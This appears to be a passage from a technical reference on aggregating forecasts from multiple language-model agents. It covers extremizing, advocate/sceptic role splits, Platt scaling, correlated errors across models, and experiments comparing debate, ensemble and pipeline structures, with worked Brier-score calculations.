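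These human forecasters had read different things, whereas copies of a model with the same summary have not. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar work out how much difference this should make. If n agents each use the same amount of information, and any two share a fraction λ of it, the ideal exponent is typically about

n / [1 + (n − 1)λ]

This is the formula for the effective number of forecasters, with shared information in place of error correlation. It is an approximation for log-odds, and it assumes that the agents together hold only a small part of the information that will decide the outcome. If three agents each forecast 70%, the exponent is 3 when they share no information, 1.5 when they share half of it, and 1.15 when they share 80%. The combined forecasts are 93%, 78% and 73%, respectively.

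If the system ignores the overlap in the agents' information and extremizes to 93% when the right answer is 70%, its expected Brier score rises from 0.210 to 0.262, which is worse than if it had said 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that with enough shared information, it can be right to move the average back toward the prior. For human teams, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Agents that have just read one another's reasons are like close collaborators, so their average should also need little extremizing.

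Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem is also a weaker guide for repeated runs of one model, because it assumes that each forecaster is calibrated. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar criticize an older theory, in which forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes, as implausible for people. But it describes five runs of one model fairly well. In that case, the runs disagree mostly because of noise, which also makes each run a little overconfident, and a plain average is about right.

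### An advocate at 90% and a sceptic at 20%

Subagents with assigned roles disagree because of those roles, rather than because of noise or different evidence. Suppose an advocate forecasts 90% and a sceptic forecasts 20%. The mean of the two probabilities is 55%, while the mean of their log-odds (2.20 and −1.39) is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 60%.

Both results depend on how far the role prompts pushed each side. An advocate told to make the strongest possible case might say 99% where one told to make a reasonable case says 90%:

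| Advocate | Sceptic | Mean | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 59.5% | 83% |
| 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 41% |
| 99% | 5% | 52% | 70% |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the average of log-odds ranges from 41% to 83%. Averaging log-odds is a good rule when forecasters report the probabilities they believe, but it works poorly for advocates because they don't report theirs.

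A designer could add a neutral agent to the two advocates and take the median of the three forecasts. If the neutral agent forecasts 45%, the median is 45% as long as one advocate's forecast is higher and the other's is lower, however extreme they are. The advocates then use compute without affecting the result. The "exterior-trimmed" pool in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, would give the same result here. That method is meant to correct the underconfidence that comes with a diverse crowd.

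The mean of two opposed forecasts has a more regular effect, which is easy to mistake for better judgment. Suppose a model would say 90% if asked neutrally, and the role prompts move it by 2 units of log-odds in each direction. The advocate says 98.5% and the sceptic 54.9%, because there is far more room below 90% than above it. Their mean is 76.7%. In the same way, a neutral forecast of 10% becomes 23.3%, and one of 50% stays where it is. This is the scale effect that Baron and colleagues describe, except that here the designer has put the errors in on purpose. (The average of log-odds would simply return the original 90%.)

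If the model is overconfident, this pull toward 50% improves its score. Suppose it gives half of its questions a 90% chance and half a 10% chance, and the events happen 75% and 25% of the time:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: 90% and 10% | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.210 |
| Mean of advocate and sceptic: 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.0003 | 0.0625 | 0.188 |
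| Platt scaling with A = 0, B = 0.5: 75% and 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.188 |

Averaging the two advocates' forecasts removed almost all of the calibration error without adding any knowledge about the events, and a single multiplication would do the same. If the model's original forecasts of 90% and 10% had been well calibrated, averaging the advocates would have worsened its Brier score from 0.090 to 0.108. A judge that moves its forecast toward 50% after reading a strong case on each side would have much the same effect, which could help or hurt.

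### A crowd of 15 models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared several combination rules on real forecasts from 15 models, ranging from small ones that Douven ran locally to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without searching the internet. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' training data.

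Douven also trained two rules on 160 older questions. One was a logistic regression that learned a weight for each model, and the other was a small neural network.

| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The average of log-odds did worse than the median. Among the ten cloud-hosted models, for which Douven gives separate scores, it scored 0.360, against 0.312 for the mean. One would expect the reverse order from a cautious crowd with varied evidence. These models were too confident, and the mean did best of the simple rules because their disagreements pulled it toward 50%.

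Even so, the mean was much worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and it was no better than chance at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. The logistic regression improved on the mean by 0.072, but always forecasting 50% would have improved on it by 0.063.

Douven attributes the success of the learned rules to differences between the models' errors. The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and it gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of those nine lowered the combined forecast. This explanation has some support, because both learned rules ranked the events better than chance. When one event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the regression gave the higher probability to the one that happened 63% of the time.

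But caution probably explains most of the gain in Brier score. The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead came from large wins on a few of them, which is what we would expect from moderate forecasts against confident ones that are sometimes badly wrong. Douven also extracted a simple formula from the neural network, which subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and puts the difference through a logistic function. It scored 0.243. Since the difference can only run from −1 to 1, the formula can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. (Up to 48 of the 94 test questions were also among those Douven used to find it.)

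Models that forecast from memory are at a severe disadvantage on recent events, so agents that can search may be much less overconfident. Douven's ranking of the rules is therefore a reason to be cautious about extremizing the forecasts of confident models, but it isn't enough to choose a rule for agents with fresh evidence.

### Does recalibrating one model do the same job?

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out that the transformations statisticians use to recalibrate an averaged forecast also work on a single forecaster's.

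Metaculus applied Platt scaling to its tournament bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, which improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. An improvement of 0.016 is small in absolute terms, but it is twice the gap between the GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 agents that Wang and colleagues tested. If a role-split system beat an uncorrected single model by 0.016, its gain would be no larger than the one Metaculus got by fitting two numbers.

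Recalibrating only one of the forecasters being compared can also change which one scores better. Phan and colleagues tested a forecasting system on 177 Metaculus questions, where it scored 0.0999 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). After Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0934 and appeared to beat the crowd, whose forecasts were not rescaled.

Another advantage of Platt scaling over opposed roles is that it can move forecasts either toward 50% or away from it. In one Metaculus tournament, the professionals made some forecasts below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. That doesn't prove the bots were underconfident, since a forecaster who knows less should stay closer to 50%. But if a model is underconfident, averaging an advocate with a sceptic will worsen the calibration that Platt scaling would improve.

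The case for using opposed roles is stronger when the system has no track record. Platt scaling requires past forecasts from the same system on similar questions, and a correction fitted to one model may be wrong for its successor. Opposed roles can be used without past data, but someone has to decide how strongly each side should argue, and without past outcomes that decision is a guess about how overconfident the model is.

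Recalibrating one model can match any gain that comes from making all its forecasts more cautious or all of them bolder, but it can't treat two forecasts of 90% differently. Suppose half of a model's 90% forecasts are for events that happen 95% of the time, and the other half are for events that happen 55% of the time. Platt scaling moves them all to 75%, for a Brier score of 0.188. A judge that could use the sceptic's case to tell the two groups apart would forecast 95% and 55% and score 0.148. The difference of 0.040 is resolution, and it would remain if both systems got the same kind of correction, fitted on earlier questions and scored on later ones.

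## Measurements of how far language models share their errors

How much an ensemble can gain, and how much opposing roles could add, depends on how similar the errors are across models and runs. Researchers have measured this similarity in several ways, mostly on tasks other than forecasting. Their results suggest that models share a good deal of error, but the largest forecasting measurement partly reflects how its author calculated it.

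### Three models on 568 forecasting questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question with its background and had to reply with only a probability, without reasoning.

Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. Across the questions, the correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

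All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This is a clear example of shared bias, though a constant bias is the easiest kind to correct.

These models are now several generations old, and they may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Removing those questions barely changed the mean correlation (0.78), but it raised the Brier scores from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, close to the score for always saying 50%. The filter also misses any question whose answer only one or two of the models had memorized. Douven found that leakage can badly distort comparisons. On a set that included older questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of ten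 cloud-hosted models. On questions newer than any model's training data, it was 9% worse.

### How unrelated forecasts get correlated errors

The definition of error is a bigger problem for Spiro's result than leakage. In ensemble theory, a forecast's error is its difference from an ideal forecast. Nobody can observe the ideal forecast, so Spiro used the outcome instead, which is the same for every model. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% counts as too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0% counts as too high. The errors are therefore correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

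Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each picks numbers at random near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.99, because for each event both errors are close to −0.5 or both are close to +0.5.

The effect is also large for forecasters who do know something. The following derivation is original to this reference. Suppose two forecasters are calibrated and equally good, and their evidence is independent given the outcome, so that once we know whether an event happened, one forecast doesn't help us predict the other. Let v be the variance of each forecaster's probabilities across questions, and u the variance of the outcomes, which is the uncertainty term b(1 − b) in the Murphy decomposition.

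1. Among all the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at p, a share p happen, so the covariance between forecasts and outcomes is v. The variance of each forecaster's errors is therefore v + u − 2v = u − v.
2. Let d be the difference between the average forecast for events that happen and the average for those that don't. The covariance between forecasts and outcomes also equals d × u, so d = v/u.
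3. The two sets of forecasts move together only because both are higher for events that happen. Their covariance is d² × u = v²/u.
4. The covariance of the errors is v²/u − 2v + u = (u − v)²/u.
5. Dividing this by the variance of the errors, u − v, gives the correlation:

error correlation = 1 − v/u

If v/u is 0.2, the correlation is 0.80, higher than the 0.77 Spiro found, even though these forecasters share no mistakes. If half the events happen, each forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.20.

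A simple case makes the formula easy to check. Half of all events happen, and each forecaster always says either 70% or 30%. Then v is 0.04, u is 0.25 and the error correlation is 0.84. If both forecasters had used the same evidence, it would have been 1:

| Two forecasters | Correlation of errors | Correlation within each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers near 50% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 70% or 30%, independent evidence | 0.84 | 0 |
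| 70% or 30%, the same evidence | 1 | 1 |

A high correlation of this kind correctly predicts that a plain average will gain little. One such forecaster has a Brier score of 0.210, and the average of infinitely many with independent evidence scores 0.176. But that average is 58% for every event that happens and 42% for every event that doesn't, so a formula that moved 58% to 100% and 42% to 0% would be right every time. No formula could do this for forecasters who all used the same evidence. The raw correlation is nearly the same for both groups, although their averages should be treated in opposite ways.

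The same effect contributes to the correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 that Clemen and Winkler found among econometric models, because a surprise in the economy affects every model's error. Spiro contrasts the language models' correlation of 0.77 with values of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds. That comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no outcomes.

Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't avoids the problem, because the outcome is constant within each group. But the result still reflects shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes, because two excellent forecasters would also raise and lower their forecasts together. Douven correlated squared errors, which gives zero for the forecasters with independent evidence in the 70%-or-30% example. If both forecasters leaned toward Yes, that measure would rise, because both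 would do worse on events that don't happen.

The most useful measure for someone deciding whether to pay for an ensemble is how much it improves on its members. Spiro doesn't report this, but we calculated it from the published Brier scores, average errors and correlations. A plain average of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best model, Claude, and 0.175 for the models on average. The gain of about 0.011 over Claude is respectable for models described as a "single oracle", though some of it may come from questions whose answers only one model had memorized. Subtracting the forecasts' average lean toward Yes would have improved the score by about another 0.012.

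How much of the 0.77 is shared error remains unknown. Spiro's models weren't calibrated, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly. Spiro also doesn't report the share of questions that resolved Yes or the correlations within each outcome.

### Whether different prompts reduce shared error

Fortuna and Bertalanič offer much better evidence of shared error, though their questions weren't about future events. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

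Two answers from the same model had errors that correlated at 0.91 across questions. For answers from different models, the figure was 0.59.

The size of the true answer also affects these correlations, because every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. To test how much this mattered, Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's errors on each question and found a mean correlation of 0.83 between models. It fell only to 0.69 when they removed the trend with the size of the true answer. Removing this trend is the equivalent of comparing forecasts within each outcome, and the remaining correlation suggests that the models go wrong on the same questions in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, too few to explain the pattern.

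A team of 30 copies of a model had a median error only 1.7% lower than a single copy's. If the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Three rounds of debate among copies cut the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

The most relevant test for role-split systems varied the prompts. Fortuna and Bertalanič took a team of five different models and gave each its own template for breaking a problem into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6%, and the variance of the shared error fell by about 10%.

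This is encouraging but weak evidence. The improvement was not statistically significant after a correction for the six prompt variants Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, or when they used the team's median answer instead of its average. Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than from variety. Revising the standard prompt for every agent reduced error by 0.20 orders of magnitude in the models tested with both versions. Giving each agent a different template reduced error by 0.10.

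Making agents disagree was much easier than making them more accurate. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased the spread of answers more than fourfold but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. A prompt that had models list factors for a program to multiply increased the team's error by 0.54 orders of magnitude.

Combining different models helped more reliably. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

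All the models were fairly small, had extended reasoning switched off and could not look anything up. No prompt told an agent to argue for a high or a low answer. The experiment therefore shows that shared error can persist when the instructions change, but not whether assigning agents to argue opposing sides would work better.

### A vote among 15 models on Colombian law

Models seem to share more of their errors on a benchmark of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models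 fail together.

The vote still did better than the models' average accuracy of 74.6%, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. It lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%. If the models' errors had been independent and the questions equally hard, a majority of 15 would have been right about 98% of the time. Overlapping errors therefore removed more than half of the vote's possible gain.

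Some of the overlap came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest were about a document the models hadn't received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". The 87% is also hard to compare with chance. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as perfect agreement.

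Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7%, so the result doesn't justify their inference that the group "knows" the answers but voting can't recover them.

### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

If stronger models share more of their errors, replacing the models in an ensemble with stronger ones would make the ensemble more accurate but reduce its advantage over its individual models.

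*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each model had picked a wrong option at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after adjusting for shared developers and, where data were available, shared architecture.

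Having the same developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers by a surprisingly small amount, 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one.

(Kim and colleagues also compared models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings. Those correlations have the same problem as Spiro's, since any quirk in the human rating enters every model's error.)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A basic adjusted score therefore takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most there could be:

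similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

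The two studies' findings support each other, but they don't establish the cause of the trend. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are more likely to involve a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect. Both studies are nearly two years old, and the models they tested answered exam questions from memory.

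*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite pattern on commonsense trick questions. Among 12 models, the five pairs with the most similar failures were all among the weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the paper measures similarity as the number of questions both models fail divided by the number at least one fails, and this ratio depends heavily on accuracy. If failures were independent, two models that each fail 80% of questions would score 0.67, compared with 0.05 for two that each fail 10%. The result is therefore poor evidence against Kim and Goel's finding.

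We also can't apply these measures directly to forecasts, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. To measure shared errors in forecasts, someone would have to calculate the correlation between recent models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, using only questions that were still open when the models answered.

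In a role-split system, the judge may reward mistakes it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues found that nine different judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. The judges in both studies were marking factual answers, which is easier than weighing two arguments about the future. The problem is likely to be worse when the judge is the same model as the advocates.

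### Twelve models against a human crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early evidence for AI ensembles in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they asked 12 models 31 open questions from a Metaculus tournament, three times each, and took the median forecast. Its Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the human forecasters, 925 of whom took part in the tournament. Douven points out that leaked answers could not have affected this comparison because the questions had not yet resolved.

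A difference of 0.01 is far too small to detect with only 31 questions. Schoenegger and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, and most of the models they tested differed by less than that.

Although the ensemble matched the human crowd, its models' errors were not necessarily independent. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened, a lean toward Yes similar to the one Spiro later found. The ensemble scored better than a typical member (about 0.23) but worse than GPT-4 alone (0.15).

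The ensemble had a lower calibration error than GPT-4 (0.041 compared with 0.075). GPT-4 still had the better Brier score, so it must have been much better at separating events that happened from those that didn't, which is called resolution. Combining GPT-4 with weaker models seems to have improved calibration and reduced resolution, though 31 questions are too few to measure either well.

Schoenegger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Taking a plain average of each model's original forecast and the human median improved the scores slightly more, to 0.13 and 0.14.

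### Is most forecasting error noise?

One recent report appears to contradict the idea that shared error limits ensembles. The Substack newsletter eugenevyborov describes seven forecasting agents, each with its own subject, that had been running since February 2026. A July announcement, *New Research — A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System* (2026), gives a Brier score of 0.194 on 73,552 resolved forecasts. Both attribute 93.5% to 99.7% of the agents' error to noise rather than bias. The newsletter defines noise as inconsistency, such as giving different answers to equivalent problems, and concludes that the usual calibration methods target only a small part of the error.

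If that were true, ensembles should work extremely well, because averaging removes inconsistency. But forecasters also make errors because they don't know everything that will decide the outcome, and a split into bias and noise leaves out this third source.

Forecasting researchers use a model that separates all three. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction. Information is the part of the forecasts' variation that tracks what will happen. Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome, such as a reaction to an irrelevant news story. The full model applies these ideas to normally distributed signals that lie behind the probabilities, but a simpler version in terms of the Brier score is enough here. Suppose a forecaster's knowledge would justify a calibrated forecast q, and the forecaster adds a constant lean and some unrelated scatter to it. Then

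Brier score = lean² + variance of the scatter + (u − variance of q)

The term in brackets is the error from missing information. For example, suppose half of all events happen and the forecaster's knowledge justifies forecasts of either 70% or 30%. The forecaster leans 5 points toward Yes and scatters by 10 points from one forecast to the next:

| Source of error | Contribution to the Brier score | Share |
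|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Noise | 0.0100 | 4% |
| Missing information | 0.2100 | 94% |
| Total | 0.2225 | 100% |

Splitting the error into only bias and noise would classify 99% of it as noise, yet averaging any number of independent runs could remove only 0.01 of the 0.2225 total error. Some of the scatter may not be independent, since several agents can react to the same irrelevant story.

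eugenevyborov uses the two-way split, and its own numbers suggest that this is what happened. If at least 93.5% of a Brier score of 0.194 were inconsistency, averaging enough independent runs would bring the score down to about 0.013. The newsletter itself gives a score of 0.096 for superforecasters, who are among the most accurate human forecasters known, although on different questions. It is hard to believe that a mediocre system would become several times more accurate than they are just by running more often.

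The conclusion about calibration doesn't follow either, because a badly overconfident forecaster can have an average error of zero if its overestimates and underestimates cancel. The bias share is then zero, although Platt scaling would improve the score. The newsletter's clearest success was a calibration correction. After repeated feedback that it was about 11 points underconfident, the biotechnology agent raised its average confidence by 7.7 points and its Brier score improved.

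Forecasting agents are nonetheless probably inconsistent. The newsletter cites independent tests in which the same model gave the same question a probability below 20% in one run and above 80% in another. With differences that large, averaging would have much more variation to remove than Fortuna and Bertalanič found in their Fermi estimates. The agents may vary more because their web searches don't all find the same pages.

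## Forecasting experiments in which all agents see the same evidence

A system that splits roles among agents may beat a single model only because it searched more, read more or kept a longer transcript. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, 2026) argue that many reported gains from multi-agent designs should count as gains from extra information unless the experiment held the information fixed.

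### What structure can add when the evidence is fixed

The March 2026 version of that paper proves that, given a fixed body of evidence, no network of agents that pass messages forward can do better on average than one ideal decision maker who reads all the evidence directly. Every message depends only on the evidence and on chance, so no message contains anything new about the outcome. The result covers rounds of debate, because each round can count as a new layer of agents.

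The network can do worse, because messages lose information. If a judge sees only a summary of the evidence, its expected Brier score rises by the mean squared difference between the probability the full evidence justifies and the probability the summary justifies. Suppose the documents justify 20% on half of the questions and 40% on the rest, but the researcher's summary leaves out the fact that distinguishes the two groups. A judge that makes perfect use of the summary will say 30% every time, and its expected Brier score will be 0.01 higher.

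Ao and colleagues found much larger losses when they passed 200 multiple-choice exam questions through chains of agents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was right 90.7% of the time on its own, 41.2% in a chain of two and 22.5% in a chain of five, which is worse than guessing among four options. A chain of three scored 43.5%, or 75.2% when its agents passed on probabilities. A model can answer these questions from memory, so the size of the loss may not carry over to forecasting. But the result suggests that any design in which the judge relies on another agent's summary could lose accuracy.

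No real model uses its evidence perfectly, so an adversarial structure could still help. The October 2026 version of the paper divides a system's error into the part that would remain even if it used its information perfectly and the excess that comes from using it badly. A critic that rereads the same documents can reduce only the excess, while a new document can reduce both parts. Experiments with fixed evidence therefore test whether arguing makes a model use its evidence better.

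### Five structures on 100 prediction markets

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed their May 2026 experiment so that all agents would see the same evidence. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The questions covered six subjects and resolved between October 2025 and April 2026, after the model's training data ended. Every agent could look up a market's description and its price history up to about a day before the outcome. None could search the web.

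They compared five structures:

- **Independent ensemble:** three agents forecast separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers.
- **Debate:** three agents read and criticize one another's forecasts, then revise them, over two rounds.
- **Orchestrator:** a planner divides the question among three specialists and combines what they send back.
- **Pipeline:** a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in sequence.
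- **Consensus:** three agents keep revising until their forecasts are within 5 percentage points of one another, for at most three rounds.

| Structure | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
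| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | – | – | – |

(The paper's text credits the pipeline with the highest resolution and the orchestrator with the highest calibration error. Its table contradicts both statements, and the table is the better guide because its components add up to the Brier scores.)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted that debate would improve calibration and reduce resolution as agents gave up minority views. Debate did have lower resolution than the independent ensemble, and therefore a worse Brier score, but its calibration error was the same, 0.020.

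Debate scored worse than the ensemble even though it used 2.3 times as many tokens.

However, these differences could easily be due to chance. None of the ten pairs of structures differed significantly, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The smallest p-values, between 0.075 and 0.082, all came from comparisons with the consensus groups. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 1,900 to 2,500 markets to confirm gaps of about the size of the one between debate and the ensemble. Those numbers imply that this gap was smaller than its standard error, so the data are also consistent with a small advantage for debate.

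One question accounted for more than half of the 0.011 gap between debate's Brier score and the ensemble's, adding about 0.006 to debate's score relative to the ensemble's. The question was whether US crude oil would hit $100 in April, and it resolved Yes. The market price implied a 59% chance, the ensemble forecast 58%, and debate forecast 12%.

In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's interpretation of this case, a minority of agents held the correct view but abandoned it under pressure to agree. That is plausible, because the consensus group also ended far below the others, at 15%. But only the agents' first forecasts could show whether any agent held the correct view and then abandoned it. Three copies of a model could also have started with the same bad argument.

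Debate did worse than the ensemble on economics (0.241 against 0.196) and geopolitics (0.212 against 0.186), better on crypto (0.086 against 0.100), and about the same on the other three subjects. Each subject had only 16 or 17 questions, so these differences are very weak evidence.

The consensus structure's extra error is hard to explain. Its agents used slightly fewer tokens than the ensemble's, so most groups can't have gone through many extra rounds. If they usually agreed at the start, the extra error must come from a few questions where discussion made the forecast much worse, or from differences in the prompts. On one market about whether an actress would get an Oscar nomination, which she did, the other four structures gave between 83% and 87%, close to the market price, while the consensus group settled on 35%.

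None of the five structures beat the market price. Without access to the news, agents could add little to a price that already reflected what traders knew, so the experiment mostly measured how well each structure avoided making a good forecast worse. A critic is less useful in that situation than when agents have to build a forecast from documents. The finding that debate reduces the resolution of forecasts may therefore not hold for systems that don't start from a market price.

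The pipeline is the best evidence here for splitting roles, though none of its three agents had to oppose another. It had the lowest calibration error and the best Brier score of the five, but neither advantage was statistically reliable. It also cost 3.6 times as much as the ensemble. The same money would have paid for about ten independent runs in the ensemble instead of three.

Ten runs might not have done much better than three. *CHAIN* (2026) tested this kind of control with the model DeepSeek-V3 on eight sets of forecasting questions. Averaging five independent forecasts instead of taking one lowered the Brier score only from 0.235 to 0.231 and expected calibration error from 0.152 to 0.149. The paper's own method, which has the model reason about causes and their timing, did better with about the same number of calls, so extra calls alone are less likely to explain every gain from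 structured reasoning. However, the method doesn't use opposing agents.

### Deliberation among three models

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used copies of one model, so their debate couldn't draw on differences between models. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested groups that combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as groups of three copies of one of these models. They gave these groups all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus AI tournament in the second quarter of 2025.

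Each of the three agents first made a forecast on its own. It then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, with instructions to review, contrast and combine the perspectives, and gave a new forecast. The group's answer was the median of the three forecasts, both before and after this single round of revision.

The agents also received background facts, which Schneider and Schramm had a model extract from Metaculus comments. In the shared-information groups, every agent got the same three packets of facts. In the distributed-information groups, each agent got one packet that the others lacked.

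| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Deliberation with shared information improved the mixed groups' log loss by 0.020, or about 4%, but the copies' scores got slightly worse. For comparison, always forecasting 50% would give a log loss of 0.693.

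The p-value of 0.017 is not as strong as it looks, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests and did not correct for that. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. On the other hand, the contrast between mixed groups and copies is fairly large. With shared information, their changes differ by 0.040, which is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of changes as independent. (The paper gives the number of same-model groups as both 202 and 606, and its test statistics fit 202.)

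The martingale theorem would lead us to expect this pattern for copies, which had no reliable way to give right answers more influence than wrong ones. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that deliberation on identical evidence "collapses into herding". The mixed groups may be an exception, because they improved even though every agent had the same facts.

One explanation is that different models use different parts of the same evidence, and reading one another's reasons lets each use more of it. That would be a real gain from deliberation. A less interesting explanation involves the median.

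Suppose three models forecast 97%, 90% and 50%, so the median is 90%. If each then moves to the group's average, all three forecasts and their median become 79%. This brings the median closer to 50% without any new evidence about the event. If the event doesn't happen, the median's log loss falls from 2.30 to 1.56, and if it does, the log loss rises from 0.11 to 0.24. Moving to the average therefore lowers the average log loss if such events fail to happen more than 15% of the time. Copies of one model usually start closer together, so moving to their average would change their forecasts less.

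Comparing the deliberated forecasts with the mean of the original forecasts would help separate these explanations. A fair test would also give the independent group more runs, since deliberation took six calls per question and the independent median took three.

Replacing three copies of a model with three different models seems to have helped at least as much as then adding a round of deliberation, and it requires no extra model calls. Before any deliberation, the mixed groups with shared information already scored 0.024 better than the groups of copies.

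The distributed-information groups were meant to test whether agents benefit from pooling facts, but even the full set of facts didn't measurably improve forecasts. It improved the independent forecasts of the mixed groups' models by 0.038 compared with no facts (p = 0.33), and those of the copies by 0.008. The similar results in the first two rows therefore don't show that pooling evidence is useless. Schneider and Schramm suggest that condensing the comments into short packets may have removed useful details or made the models overconfident.

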